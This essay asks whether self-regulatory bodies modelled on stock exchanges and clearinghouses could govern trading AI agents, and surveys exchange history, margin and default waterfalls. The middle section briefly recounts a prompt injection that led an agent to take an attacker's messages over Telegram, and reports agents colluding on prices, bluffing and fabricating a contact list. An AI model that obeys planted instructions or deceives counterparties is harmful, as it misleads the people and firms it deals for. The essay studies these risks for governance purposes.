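# Can ecosystems of AI agents be governed by self-regulatory organizations?

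## What is a self-regulatory organization, and what would it govern among AI agents?

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for its members, checks whether they comply and punishes those who do not. The best-known examples come from finance. Stock exchanges set rules for the brokers who trade on them, and in the United States the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees securities firms without running a market. Government agencies usually supervise SROs, though this supervision ranges from close to minimal.

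AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying, negotiating or writing code, with little human direction. Companies use them mostly for internal work, but some agents already deal with outsiders, some of whom have begun to use agents too. When two companies' agents trade, neither company controls both sides of the deal. Brokers on an exchange have always been in that position, and private rules backed by the threat of expulsion were one way to handle it. Whether a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could do the same for agents depends on what SROs do and what there would be to govern.

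### The functions of an SRO

*Self-Regulation in Securities Markets*, a World Bank study (Carson, 2011), lists three main functions of a self-regulatory organization (SRO): making rules, supervising members and markets, and enforcing the rules through investigation and discipline. The study treats admission to membership as part of regulating members, but it can be counted as a fourth function. In practice it comes first, because an SRO can normally discipline only the firms and licensed individuals that belong to it. It normally cannot discipline an investor who manipulates a share price or an executive who lies about a company's earnings.

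An SRO gets its power from a contract, a statute or both. A firm that signs a membership agreement accepts the rulebook. In the United States, Carson notes, this contract gives an SRO more power over its members than the government regulator has under the law. A contract can also cross borders where a statute may not, according to *Model for Effective Regulation* (2000), written by a committee of SROs within the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of market regulators. The committee wrote to promote self-regulation, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, but reach across borders matters for software that can deal with a supplier in any country. However, a contract binds only those who sign it.

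Clearinghouses add a fifth function, which is to guarantee trades. A clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and completes the trade if one side defaults, drawing on collateral from each member (margin) and a default fund that all members pay into. US law classes clearing agencies as SROs alongside exchanges. Carson treats them as SROs of a limited kind, since their rules mostly cover how members use the clearing service, not how they deal with customers. But the guarantee directly protects the other side of the trade, whereas discipline, such as a fine or an expulsion, only punishes the defaulter.

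SROs differ most in how independent they are of the state. At one end are private clubs. FINRA's predecessor began as a voluntary association of investment bankers whose members ran the disciplinary process themselves, and Britain's Takeover Panel, which polices bids for companies, at first relied entirely on voluntary compliance with its code. At the other end, a government agency does the regulating, as in Britain after the Financial Services Authority absorbed the powers of the country's financial SROs. Supervised SROs fall between the two, and a government agency can approve, change or overturn their rules and sanctions. Carson places exchanges with a few regulatory duties, exchanges with many, and independent membership bodies in that order along this range.

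The term "self-regulatory organization" can mislead. Hester Peirce, in a paper for the Mercatus Center, argued that FINRA "is not the self-regulatory organization (SRO) some imagine it to be" because it has wide powers that the government enforces, yet is not accountable to the industry as a club would be, or to the public as an agency must be. Anyone proposing an SRO for AI agents therefore has to specify who could overrule it and whether members could leave and keep trading. Even the SROs on IOSCO's committee called government oversight "an essential element".

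### Agents, operators and developers

Suppose a company sets up a purchasing agent to find server hardware, and a supplier has a sales agent that quotes prices and closes deals. The two agents exchange offers over several days and settle on a quantity, a price and a delivery date. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study they wrote for the Australian government at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization.

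Each agent consists of a large language model and the software around it, which together run a loop. The model produces a plan, the software turns the plan into an action such as sending an offer, and the supplier's reply goes back to the model to start the next step. An operator is the person or organization that runs an agent and on whose behalf it acts, so the buying company is the purchasing agent's operator. The developer is the company that trained the model. Often another firm between the two sells ready-made agents built on the developer's model. The buyer and the supplier may well depend on the same developer without knowing it.

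In the example from Reid and colleagues, the buyer authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000, realizes midway that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own access system. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The supplier's agent has done nothing wrong, and the supplier may already have set stock aside. The buyer cannot cancel on its own. Its practical recourse is the dispute process of the marketplace where the two agents met, if there is one.

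That fault lay in ordinary access software. A deeper difficulty comes from how developers build the models. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training a model to writing a contract: nobody can specify in advance everything the agent should do, so gaps remain, and "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An operator can tell its agent to deal fairly and still find that it has bluffed about a rival offer. (Words such as "bluff" or "collude" describe what an agent does and the effect it has. They imply nothing about human-like intent.)

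Deals between AI agents were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues talked with marketplaces, insurers, banks and startups, and found that companies rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. The firm Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers' negotiators are human. Most of what follows is therefore about a market that is only starting to form.

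### Three tiers of governance

An operator's options for dealing with a bad deal depend on where the deal happened. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organization runs every agent. If the purchasing agent passes its order to a payments agent in the same company, that company can inspect both, change their permissions and shut them down. The company relies on internal controls, which can fail, but it doesn't need an SRO, just as a brokerage doesn't need one to supervise its own staff.

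In *federated governance*, several organizations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party may set them as a condition of entry. Each organization still governs its own agents, while the shared rules govern interactions between different organizations' agents. For example, the rules may require a common message format or a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final.

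In *open environments*, no one governs the whole system. The purchasing agent might find a supplier through a public directory, with no shared rules and no one to vouch for the supplier's agent. Some operators may voluntarily adopt common standards, but they cannot make others follow them. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown counterparty as a possible adversary.

The federated tier is the one that resembles an exchange. It has a boundary, conditions of entry, common rules and someone with the authority to suspend participants, and Reid and colleagues place online marketplaces in it. The resemblance is weaker in who makes the rules. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace accept terms that Amazon wrote, which is closer to regulation by the marketplace's owner than to self-regulation. Modern exchanges have moved in the same direction, though. Many are now companies with outside shareholders,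 and Carson observes that exchanges listed on the stock market are, strictly speaking, no longer self-regulatory bodies, even though most still police at least some of their participants' conduct. The federated tier can therefore include both platforms that regulate their users and groups of operators that regulate themselves.

The open tier lacks nearly everything that an exchange depends on. A club could still form there, as FINRA's predecessor did among dealers who traded off the exchanges, but Carson warns that a voluntary system works less well if any significant firm stays out. Agents can also be drawn across the boundary between the tiers. The security firm Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions could make an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, open a new channel on the messaging service Telegram and take messages there from an attacker's bot. If a supplier's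 agent lured the purchasing agent off a marketplace this way, the marketplace could no longer monitor their dealings or handle their disputes.

### Harms that no single operator can stop

Even careful operators would need a common body because some harms arise from interactions between agents, and each operator sees only its own side of an interaction.

Collusion is the clearest case. Suppose several suppliers tell their sales agents to maximize profit. When one agent cuts its price, the others match it, and when it raises its price, they often follow. Over many rounds, prices settle above the competitive level without the agents ever exchanging messages. A supplier that audited its own agent would find it following instructions, and would have little reason to look harder because it profits at the buyers' expense. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms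 reached such prices in repeated games. Reid and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers. Those algorithms were not language models. The evidence for agents built on language models points the same way but is weaker, because it comes from simulations.

Fraud is hard to stop because the victim can't see enough of what the other side is doing. A sales agent may report that goods have shipped when they have not, or deal honestly on small orders and cheat on a large one. The buyer can check its own agent's records, but it learns nothing about the supplier's agent from them. Reputation scores help only if the reviewers are real. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Having many agents is not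 fraud, but a supplier could just as easily create many agents to pose as satisfied customers.

Agents can also spread errors to one another. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital workspace, one agent made up a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it was not real. A single organization ran the experiment and could step in. If the agents had belonged to four different companies, each company would have seen only its own agent working on a plausible request, based on a file from another agent.

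Shared models make this worse, since a second agent is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Purchasing agents that react alike could also all switch to the cheapest supplier, drive up its price, and then all leave. This example is hypothetical, but no buyer could prevent it by restraining its own agent.

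A common body could compare prices across sellers, combine records from both sides of a deal and pause trading, but only among participants that had agreed to let it.

### Regulating conduct or regulating developers

The term "SRO for AI" can refer to two different kinds of body. One would regulate developers. Its members would be the companies that train advanced models, and its rules would cover areas such as pre-release safety testing and model security. Several proposals from 2026 are of this kind. The other would regulate transactions and conduct among agents. Its members would most naturally be the agents' operators, perhaps along with the marketplaces where the agents meet.

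The server purchase shows how little the two overlap. The developer could have passed every safety test and the purchasing agent would still have overspent, because the fault was in how the buyer's systems passed on a changed limit. A conduct body could settle that dispute and penalize the buyer without knowing how the developer tested its model. Securities markets draw a similar line. An exchange disciplines a broker that breaks a trading rule, but not the company that sold the broker its computers, which is not a member.

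The line between overseeing conduct and overseeing models is less clear for AI. When thousands of agents run on one model, a flaw in that model can affect the market as a whole, and no operator can fix it. A conduct body would therefore need at least some information from developers, such as which agents share a model. This gives the two bodies a reason to cooperate, but neither could replace the other.

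### Four tests

Writing rules is the easy function, because anybody can publish a code of conduct for agents. The other functions each depend on real-world conditions, and these conditions provide four tests for any proposed form of self-regulation.

A self-regulatory organization needs to be able to identify its members, because admission and expulsion mean little if an expelled member can return under a new name (known as whitewashing). An AI agent's identity can last only for a single task. Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to an accountable person or organization, but they add that open environments have no widely trusted issuer of the credentials this would require.

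Self-regulation depends on members having something to lose. In many countries a broker has to belong to the main exchange to stay in business, so expulsion is a serious penalty. Reid and colleagues write that an agent "faces no real consequences" for breaking a rule, and it can't be threatened with dismissal or a lawsuit. Somebody behind the agent therefore has to stand to lose something, such as a deposit, a valuable reputation or access to a marketplace that has no good substitute.

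**Can anyone observe a breach?** A missed delivery is easy to establish. Tacit collusion is harder because it may show up only as a pattern in prices across many sellers, and rising costs can produce the same pattern. Even a breach of a simple contract term can be hard to establish if the two agents interpret a "deadline" field differently. An SRO needs records from both sides and an agreed way to interpret them.

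**Can money cover the loss?** This question matters most for a guarantee. If the purchasing agent overspends by $10,000 and the buyer refuses to pay, a fund could reimburse the supplier. Money can't recover confidential data once it has passed to another company's agent. It could compensate for overcharging through collusion, but the people who overpaid are mostly customers outside the membership. A fund that members set up to protect one another owes those customers nothing unless its rules or a government require it to pay them.

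## How did exchanges make traders obey private rules?

The first stockbrokers had to deal with fraud and default among people they barely knew, often without the courts. Governments in Amsterdam, London and New York distrusted speculation and refused to enforce many of the contracts that brokers made with one another. The brokers kept trading anyway, relying at first on reputation and later on clubs that could fine or expel a member who broke his word.

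### Trading without the courts

The Dutch East India Company sold shares to the public in 1602, and within a few years Amsterdam traders were selling those shares forward, agreeing on a price months before delivery. Some sold shares they did not own, hoping to buy them more cheaply before the delivery date. When the share price fell from 200 to 130 in 1608, officials blamed these short sellers. The government banned the practice in 1610 and repeated the ban six times by 1677, which suggests that the bans had little effect.

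The ban gave losing traders a way out. Suppose a buyer had agreed to pay 500 for a share and the price had dropped to 400 by delivery day. If the seller had never owned the share, the buyer could refuse to take it and no court would make him pay. Traders called this an "appeal to Frederick", after Frederick Henry, who led the Dutch when several of the bans were issued. Yet Joseph de la Vega, a broker who described the market in 1688, wrote of losers who sold their last valuables to pay what they owed. Stringham (2003), in *The extralegal development of securities trading in seventeenth-century Amsterdam*, attributes this to reputation, since traders had to keep their bargains if they wanted others to keep dealing with them. Clerks who speculated in miniature shares, each a tenth of a normal one, also hired a cashier to record every bargain and tell each side what it owed on settlement day.

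Courts mattered more than this account implies. In the decades before 1640, the Court of Holland settled who owned a share after a transfer and ruled that a seller had to deliver a genuine share, free of other people's claims. These rulings covered only lawful trades, but they drew new traders into the market. The private clubs that handled short sales formed later, among traders who knew which contracts the courts would not enforce. Traders relied on reputation to enforce the riskiest contracts, but public law still determined who owned the shares.

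*The Emergence of the London Stock Exchange as a Self-Policing Club* (Stringham, 2002) describes how London's brokers needed several attempts to find an effective way to enforce their own rules. After Parliament moved to license brokers in 1696, most of them left the Royal Exchange for nearby coffeehouses, especially Jonathan's. The regulars there called a broker who failed to pay a "lame duck" and threw him out. Some defaulters came back and dealt with people who did not know their record, so the regulars began writing defaulters' names on a blackboard. In 1762, a group of 150 brokers rented the whole coffeehouse for their exclusive use, each paying £8 a year. A broker they had ejected sued and won, and Jonathan's had to stay open to outsiders.

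The brokers got their own building in 1773, but they let in anyone who paid a daily fee, so unreliable traders could get in. In 1801 the owners began admitting only subscribers, who paid ten guineas a year and needed a committee's approval. One member refused to pay a fine, others resisted the new rules, and the arrangement failed within months. Its supporters raised money for a new building and started again with brokers who accepted the rules. They didn't publish a rulebook until 1812.

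The lawsuit over Jonathan's supports the conclusion that London brokers didn't need a court to enforce their trades, but did need the law to let them exclude people from their club. Excluded brokers challenged the club again in 1810 by asking Parliament for a public market, and the club survived because the attempt failed. Stringham takes London as evidence that brokers can police themselves without the state, which is a broader conclusion than the lawsuit supports.

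After a crash in 1792, New York's legislature barred courts from enforcing "time contracts", the local name for forward trades, and outlawed outdoor auctions of securities, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. That May a group of brokers signed the Buttonwood agreement, promising to charge customers a commission of at least a quarter of one percent and to give one another preference in their dealings. The agreement contained nothing about fraud, default or punishment. Popular accounts treat its signing as the founding of the New York Stock Exchange, though the historian Peter Eisenstadt has challenged that story.

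Rules of that kind came in 1817, when seven firms and 13 individual brokers adopted a constitution. Banner (1998) argues in *The Origin of the New York Stock Exchange, 1791-1860* that the brokers' board became more valuable because courts refused to enforce an important class of trades, so for decades nobody else could settle many of the brokers' disputes. If he is right, this refusal also strengthened the threat of expulsion, because an expelled broker had nowhere else to take those disputes.

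### From admission to the sale of a seat

An exchange's control over its members began with admission. London's committee voted on each applicant. The SEC Historical Society reports that New York's board watched its members' finances closely and had raised its initiation fee to $400 by 1848, when it had 75 members. The high fee kept out brokers with little money and gave those who paid it something to lose.

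A broker accepted the rulebook when he joined. New York's 1817 rules set expulsion as the penalty for a fictitious sale, in which two members only pretend to trade. If a broker defaulted on a trade he had made for a client, he owed the money himself unless he could produce a client whom a majority of the board considered able to pay. Later rules were deliberately vague. They let the governing committee punish conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", so a member gained nothing by finding a trick that no specific rule mentioned.

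Exchange members decided disputes over trades between fellow members. In New York, the whole membership did this at first, and an arbitration committee took over later. Customers could also use arbitration from 1872, as the exchange's chairman, Phelan (1987), told a member of Congress. The arbitrators could not seize anyone's property, so they relied on the loser's wish to remain a member to enforce their decisions.

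Chicago's grain merchants solved that problem with the help of the state. They had founded the Chicago Board of Trade in 1848 as a voluntary association, and in 1859 the Illinois legislature granted it a charter. The charter let the board's arbitrators summon witnesses, and it let the winner of an arbitration file the award with the circuit court and collect on it like a court judgment. A trader who had agreed to arbitrate could therefore no longer escape the result by resigning. The charter also required members who used the board's grain inspectors to accept their findings on weight and quality, which left fewer matters open to dispute.

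New York's brokers chose to remain a private association. J. Edward Meeker, the exchange's economist, explained why in *The Work of the Stock Exchange*: a legislature that grants a charter can also control the terms of membership, whereas the exchange's power to discipline came from its contract with each member. Chicago's board accepted that lawmakers might interfere in return for legal force for its awards. New York's exchange kept its independence but lacked that legal force, so it had to make membership valuable enough that members would obey its rules.

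Exchanges fined members for minor breaches. In New York, a member who refused to stand in as president or secretary paid between $1 and $5. London's committee gave its fines to charity, so it had no financial reason to impose them. Exchanges usually suspended insolvent brokers to prevent further losses, and the committee could later readmit them or refuse to. The New York exchange suspended a member named Des Marets when he became insolvent in 1883, and its governing committee then refused to readmit him because it decided he had done business recklessly.

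The heaviest penalty was the loss of a seat, the brokers' term for a membership. Meeker describes how the New York exchange merged with two rival groups in 1869, limited itself to 1,060 members, and sold only 40 more seats when it expanded in 1879. Newcomers therefore usually had to buy a seat from a departing member, and seats became expensive. According to the complaint in *Belton v. Hatch*, the exchange sold the seat of a member named Des Marets for $25,000 and kept the money. His assignee tried to recover it in that 1888 case, which the SEC Historical Society counts among those in which courts shielded the exchange from outside challenge.

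Courts set some limits. In an earlier case, they upheld the expulsion of a member named Hutchinson but ruled that the exchange could not simply confiscate his seat, because it was his property. Exchanges had a stronger claim to a seat when its owner owed money to other members. In *Hyde v. Woods* (1876), the US Supreme Court upheld a San Francisco exchange's rule that money from the sale of a defaulter's seat would repay fellow members before anyone else. The member had bought his seat on those terms, so his outside creditors had no right to better terms.

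### Why would traders pay to check a record?

Expulsion and blacklisting work only if other traders know who has cheated and refuse to deal with them. In a coffeehouse, listing cheaters' names on one blackboard was enough to inform everyone. In a larger market, people have to collect this information and look it up, and each trader would prefer to leave both jobs to others.

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) built a mathematical model of how a private judge could solve this problem. They based it loosely on the "law merchant", commercial rules that medieval merchants are said to have applied among themselves, and on the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

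In the model, every trader meets a new stranger in each round. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner suffers a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Since no two traders ever meet again, and nobody knows anyone else's past, everyone cheats. The model then adds a judge who has no police but keeps a list of unpaid judgments, and each round runs as follows:

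1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can complain, at some cost, but only if he paid for the check in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheater either pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge adds him to the list, and nobody who checks will deal honestly with him again.

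Traders pay to consult the record because of step 3. A trader who skips the check saves the fee but loses the right to complain, and his partner, who can see that he skipped it, will cheat him. By checking, he also learns whether his partner is a known cheat and, if so, refuses to trade, so traders who cheat lose business. The fees also support the judge in years without disputes.

For the system to work, damages have to be the right size. They must cost the cheater at least what he gained, and they must cover the victim's cost of complaining, or no victim will bother. But paying them must cost the cheater no more than his future trade is worth, or he will leave instead. Milgrom and colleagues put these requirements into one condition:

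(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C)

Here Q is the fee for a check, C is the cost of a complaint, and J is the damages. The cheater's cost of paying those damages is f(J), which includes anything lost in the transfer, and f(C) is his cost of paying damages equal to C. A cheater earns α from an honest partner. The value today of earning 1 in the next round is δ, which is close to 1 when people trade often.

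One of the paper's examples only just meets the condition. Cheating earns 7, which is 6 more than honesty. A check costs a third of an honest trader's profit, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever the cheater hands over is lost. Damages of 3 then cover the complaint and cost the cheater 6, which cancels his gain. Each future trade would earn him two-thirds after the cost of a check. If δ is 0.9, his future trade is worth two-thirds times 9, or 6, so paying the damages is barely worthwhile. If he traded less often and δ fell to 0.8, his future trade would be worth only about 2.7, and he would keep the money and disappear.

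The model shows how private judges could help enforce contracts, but it is less reliable as a history of the Champagne fairs. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (Almendares, 2025) notes that some scholars doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues themselves wrote that those who ran the fairs controlled entry and jailed merchants caught cheating, which the judge in their model cannot do. These findings don't undermine the logic of tying the right to complain to a duty to check a trading partner's record, but they make the fairs poor evidence that merchants could manage without a state.

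The judge also has to be honest. Milgrom and colleagues showed that a judge who extorts money from honest traders can lose more in fees than he gains. They found it harder to rule out bribery, where a cheater pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, because both profit from the lie.

### When does the threat of expulsion work?

An exchange can punish a cheat by taking away his membership, and a simple calculation shows when this is enough. Let G be what a member would gain by breaking a rule, p the chance that the exchange catches and expels him, and V the value he would lose with his membership. If he breaks the rule, he gains G but can expect to lose p × V. He does better by obeying when

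p × V > G

Suppose a seat is worth $400,000 and a member who breaks the rules has a 50% chance of being caught. His expected loss is $200,000, so the threat of losing the seat deters violations that would gain him up to that amount. A member who cared only about money would still make a fictitious sale that earned him $300,000.

For AI agents, p and V correspond to two of the four tests: observing a breach and having something to lose.

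In practice p, the chance of expulsion, is lower than the chance of detection, because a committee may catch a member and let him stay. New York's governing committee tended to be lenient unless the exchange itself was under threat. If a committee expels only half of the cheats it catches, p in the example falls to a quarter, and the threat of expulsion deters gains only up to $100,000. In *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets*, Mahoney wants exchanges to write more of the rules, but he concedes that government agencies have a clear advantage in investigating and punishing wrongdoing. An exchange can partly make up for weak detection by taking back the profit as well as expelling the cheat. He then keeps his gain only if he escapes, and if the odds of being caught and expelled are even, the threat deters gains up to $400,000.

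The price of a seat can also overstate V. An expelled member who is allowed to sell his seat for $400,000 and keep the money loses only whatever membership was worth to him beyond the market price, plus the damage to his reputation. After the ruling on Hutchinson's seat, exchanges could not confiscate a seat outright, so expulsion was a weaker threat than seat prices suggested, except against a member who owed money to the others.

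A market crash can raise G quickly. The price of East India shares in Amsterdam fell by about 35% between 1664 and 1665, and a trader named Sebastiaen da Cunha, who had agreed to buy at the old prices, asked the Court of Holland to void his contracts. The court did so in 1667, which may have saved him as much as 50,000 guilders. Several more traders refused to pay in 1672, after the price had halved within a year. A crash about half as severe in 1688 led to no similar wave of refusals. This roughly fits the condition, since most traders kept their word until doing so cost more than their place in the market was worth. Refusals could also spread, because traders had balanced their purchases against their sales. When one trader refused to pay, his counterparties faced unexpected losses and had more reason to default themselves.

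### What members gained and what the public paid

Keeping outsiders out gave members more reliable trading partners and let them charge more. Under the Buttonwood agreement, brokers who had signed had to charge a customer at least $25 in commission on a $10,000 stock purchase. The early New York board also barred visitors and did not let members publish its prices, so customers had little way to check whether they had got a fair deal. According to the SEC Historical Society, members later released prices, first weekly and then daily, after they realized that this gave them more influence over the wider market than secrecy did.

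Banner concludes that self-regulation enabled the brokers both "to create wealth and to capture wealth from nonmembers". The two are hard to separate because both raise the value of a seat. Suppose a seat brings in $40,000 a year and sells for ten times that amount, $400,000. If half of the income comes from fixed commissions, price competition would cut the seat's value to $200,000. If a broker who cheats has a 50% chance of being caught, the largest gain from cheating that expulsion could deter would then fall from $200,000 to $100,000. The inflated commissions that customers pay therefore also help keep brokers honest, but brokers have an incentive to keep commissions high even when a lower rate would be enough to do so.

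How far members can overcharge depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. Mahoney argues that competing exchanges have strong incentives to adopt rules that investors value, such as bans on manipulation. London's history offers some support for this. Its brokers competed with private offices, regional exchanges and traders at the Bank of England, and the London exchange dropped some burdensome rules for fear of losing business. In 1877 a government inquiry praised the exchange's rules as "salutary to the interests of the public" and found them quicker than the courts.

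But competition also makes expulsion a weaker threat, since a broker who can trade elsewhere loses less when a club throws him out. Milgrom and colleagues found a similar problem at the medieval fairs, where a merchant could cheat someone at a small fair and still be allowed to trade in Champagne. A record of past cheating is most useful when it covers nearly everyone. That favors one large market over several small ones, but it also leaves customers with fewer alternatives.

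Customers also had little say in what members punished. A broker who defaulted on other brokers hurt the members who judged him, but one who overcharged or misled the public might not. Scandals of that kind led American policymakers in the 1930s to conclude that exchanges served their members at investors' expense.

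## How does a clearinghouse guarantee trades, and when has the guarantee failed?

A modern clearinghouse guarantees trades by paying what a defaulting member owes. In 1902, the Chicago Board of Trade could discipline a defaulter, but expelling him did not repay the people he owed, and the board left members to collect their own debts. When a member, George Phillips, went bankrupt that year, the losses reached the accounts of 748 members, more than 42% of the membership, according to *Contracting Innovations and the Evolution of Exchange Clearinghouses* (Moser, 1998). A clearinghouse's guarantee depends on how much money backs it and how well someone monitors the risks.

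### Replacing the other side of a trade

When two members agree on a trade, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones. It buys from the seller and sells to the buyer at the same price, so neither has to care whether the other is solvent. Because each of its purchases has a matching sale, the clearinghouse neither gains nor loses when prices move, provided that everyone pays.

The clearinghouse can also cancel a member's trades against one another, which is called netting. In Moser's example, four traders deal in contracts for 5,000 bushels of wheat. A sells to B at $1.00 a bushel, B sells to A at $0.95, C sells to B at $0.97, and D sells to C at $0.93. Each side must deposit $250 per contract, and the clearinghouse values every contract at the latest price, $0.93.

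| Trader | Trades | Gain or loss | Still open after netting | Deposit before netting | Deposit after netting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sold at $1.00, bought at $0.95 | +$250 | Nothing | $500 | $0 |
| B | Bought at $1.00 and $0.97, sold at $0.95 | −$450 | One purchase | $750 | $250 |
| C | Sold at $0.97, bought at $0.93 | +$200 | Nothing | $500 | $0 |
| D | Sold at $0.93 | $0 | One sale | $250 | $250 |

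B pays in $450, and the clearinghouse passes $250 to A and $200 to C. Total deposits fall from $2,000 to $500. B is also safer. Before, if D had failed to pay C, C might have failed to pay B.

Traders can net without a guarantor. In Chicago they formed voluntary "rings", whose members agreed to settle with one another at a common price. But in a ring, B would have had to accept D in place of C and worry about whether D could pay. The clearinghouse that the Chicago board opened in 1883 handled payments but did not guarantee trades. It processed 26,986 checks in its first fourteen weeks, where the old method would have needed 260,000.

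### Margin

A clearinghouse has to stop losses from building up, and it does this with two kinds of margin. Variation margin is what a member pays, usually every day, to cover the losses so far on its open positions. If wheat rises from $0.93 to $0.96, D has lost $150 on his sale and pays that amount to the clearinghouse, which passes it to B.

Initial margin is the $250 deposit. It is meant to cover any losses between a member's last payment and when the clearinghouse gets rid of that member's positions. Suppose wheat jumps overnight from $0.93 to $1.00 and D cannot pay. The clearinghouse still owes B $350, so after taking D's deposit it is $100 short. It also has to buy a contract to replace D's, and its loss grows if the price rises further before it does.

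A clearinghouse sets initial margin by estimating how far prices could move and how long it would need to close a position, then deciding how confident it wants to be that the deposit will be enough. International standards require at least 99% confidence, according to *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. More margin makes the guarantee safer, but it ties up money and makes trading more expensive. Margin calls can also drain cash from healthy members at a bad time. In the days after Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, several large clearinghouses called for about $27 billion in margin, five times the usual daily amount.

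### The default waterfall

Suppose a member defaults and the clearinghouse loses $100 million in closing its positions. The clearinghouse draws on its resources in a fixed order, the default waterfall:

| Source of money | Amount | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's margin | $70 million | $30 million |
| Defaulter's contribution to the default fund | $5 million | $25 million |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | $5 million | $20 million |
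| Surviving members' contributions to the default fund | $20 million | $0 |

The defaulter's trading partners are paid in full. If there are 20 surviving members of equal size, each loses $1 million, including those that never dealt with the defaulter. The survivors normally have to refill the fund as well. The clearinghouse uses its own capital before theirs, so that its owners lose money if it sets margin too low. No global standard sets the size of that capital.

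A bigger loss can exhaust the fund. If the loss were $150 million and the survivors had paid $50 million into the fund, $20 million would remain uncovered. The clearinghouse could then make a cash call for another $1 million from each member. Or it could keep part of the variation margin it owed members whose positions had gained. If it owed them $100 million that day, it would pay only $80 million.

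Both tools can make a crisis worse. Members may refuse a cash call to protect themselves, and a member that had traded to offset a loss elsewhere would lose part of its protection. Standards require a clearinghouse to hold enough money to survive the default of its largest member, or of its two largest if it handles complex products or matters to the financial systems of several countries. That money is of limited help if many members fail together.

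### Why members watch one another, and when they stop

Before clearinghouses guaranteed trades, traders checked the people they dealt with. In 1923, the Chicago board's rules committee was still telling members to stay informed about their trading partners' finances. A guarantee removes a seller's reason to check buyers, because the seller gets paid even if a reckless buyer defaults. Sharing losses gives members a different reason to care about each other's finances, because if one defaults and its own money doesn't cover the loss, the others have to pay.

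The strength of this reason depends on how many members share the loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a risky member will default and cost the survivors $20 million, and that a thorough check costing $300,000 would prevent it. Without the check, the group expects to lose $2 million, so the check is worth paying for. But if there are 20 survivors, each expects to lose only $100,000, so none of them will pay for the check alone. With four survivors, each would expect to lose $500,000 and would have reason to pay even if nobody else did. This problem would be severe in a clearinghouse for AI agents with thousands of members.

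Members can solve it by paying the clearinghouse, through fees on their trades, to do the checking. The clearinghouse also sees the positions each member holds with it, which rivals would not show one another. Moser argues that guarantors monitored their members because defaults now cost them money. He quotes the manager of Kansas City's clearinghouse, who wrote that "close tab must be kept on the position of each member" and who had wide freedom to set how much margin to demand.

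Pirrong (2006) argues in *Rocket Science, Default Risk and The Organization of Derivatives Markets* that sharing default risk saves money when everyone can judge the risk, but that members may take more risk once others share the losses, and some know more than others about what their positions are worth. This unequal knowledge is a bigger problem for complicated private contracts, which traders often value with proprietary models. If a clearinghouse can't value a position, it can't set the right margin for it, and the members who understand the position best can leave the others to bear more of the risk than they realize.

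### From Le Havre to Chicago

The first clearinghouse to protect traders fully against one another's defaults opened in Le Havre, France, in 1882. It handled coffee futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell coffee at a later date. *The Value of Central Clearing* (Vuillemey, 2020) uses its opening to measure the value of a guarantee.

Vuillemey used a triple-difference design because Le Havre's coffee trade might have grown after 1882 even without the clearinghouse. The design starts with the change in Le Havre's coffee trade and removes changes that also occurred at other ports or in other products. For example, growth in coffee imports at every port would not count as an effect of the clearinghouse, and neither would growth in everything that passed through Le Havre.

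Vuillemey found that the clearinghouse shifted coffee trade across Europe toward Le Havre. Records of individual traders suggested two reasons. Some people had found no safe way to protect themselves against price changes, and others had stayed away because they could not tell sound trading partners from weak ones. New traders entered once the guarantee removed the need to tell them apart. *Value of Central Clearing* (2019), his slides on the same research, attributes the innovation to protection against default, not to netting.

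The study covers one commodity in one port, but other exchanges apparently thought central clearing was worthwhile. *Hedging and Trade* (Vuillemey 2018), an early version of the study, reports that nine in Europe adopted it within a decade. The entry of new traders is especially significant because Le Havre's clearinghouse made it safer to admit strangers, whom brokers in London and New York had kept out to make trading safer.

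In the United States, Minneapolis adopted a full guarantee in 1891. Its clearing association became "buyer to the seller and seller to the buyer", and its manager could demand whatever margin he thought necessary to protect it. Only exchange members could buy shares in the association, and shareholders could lose no more than their shares and deposits. This cap protected them from ruin, but it also meant that a big enough default would leave some trades unpaid.

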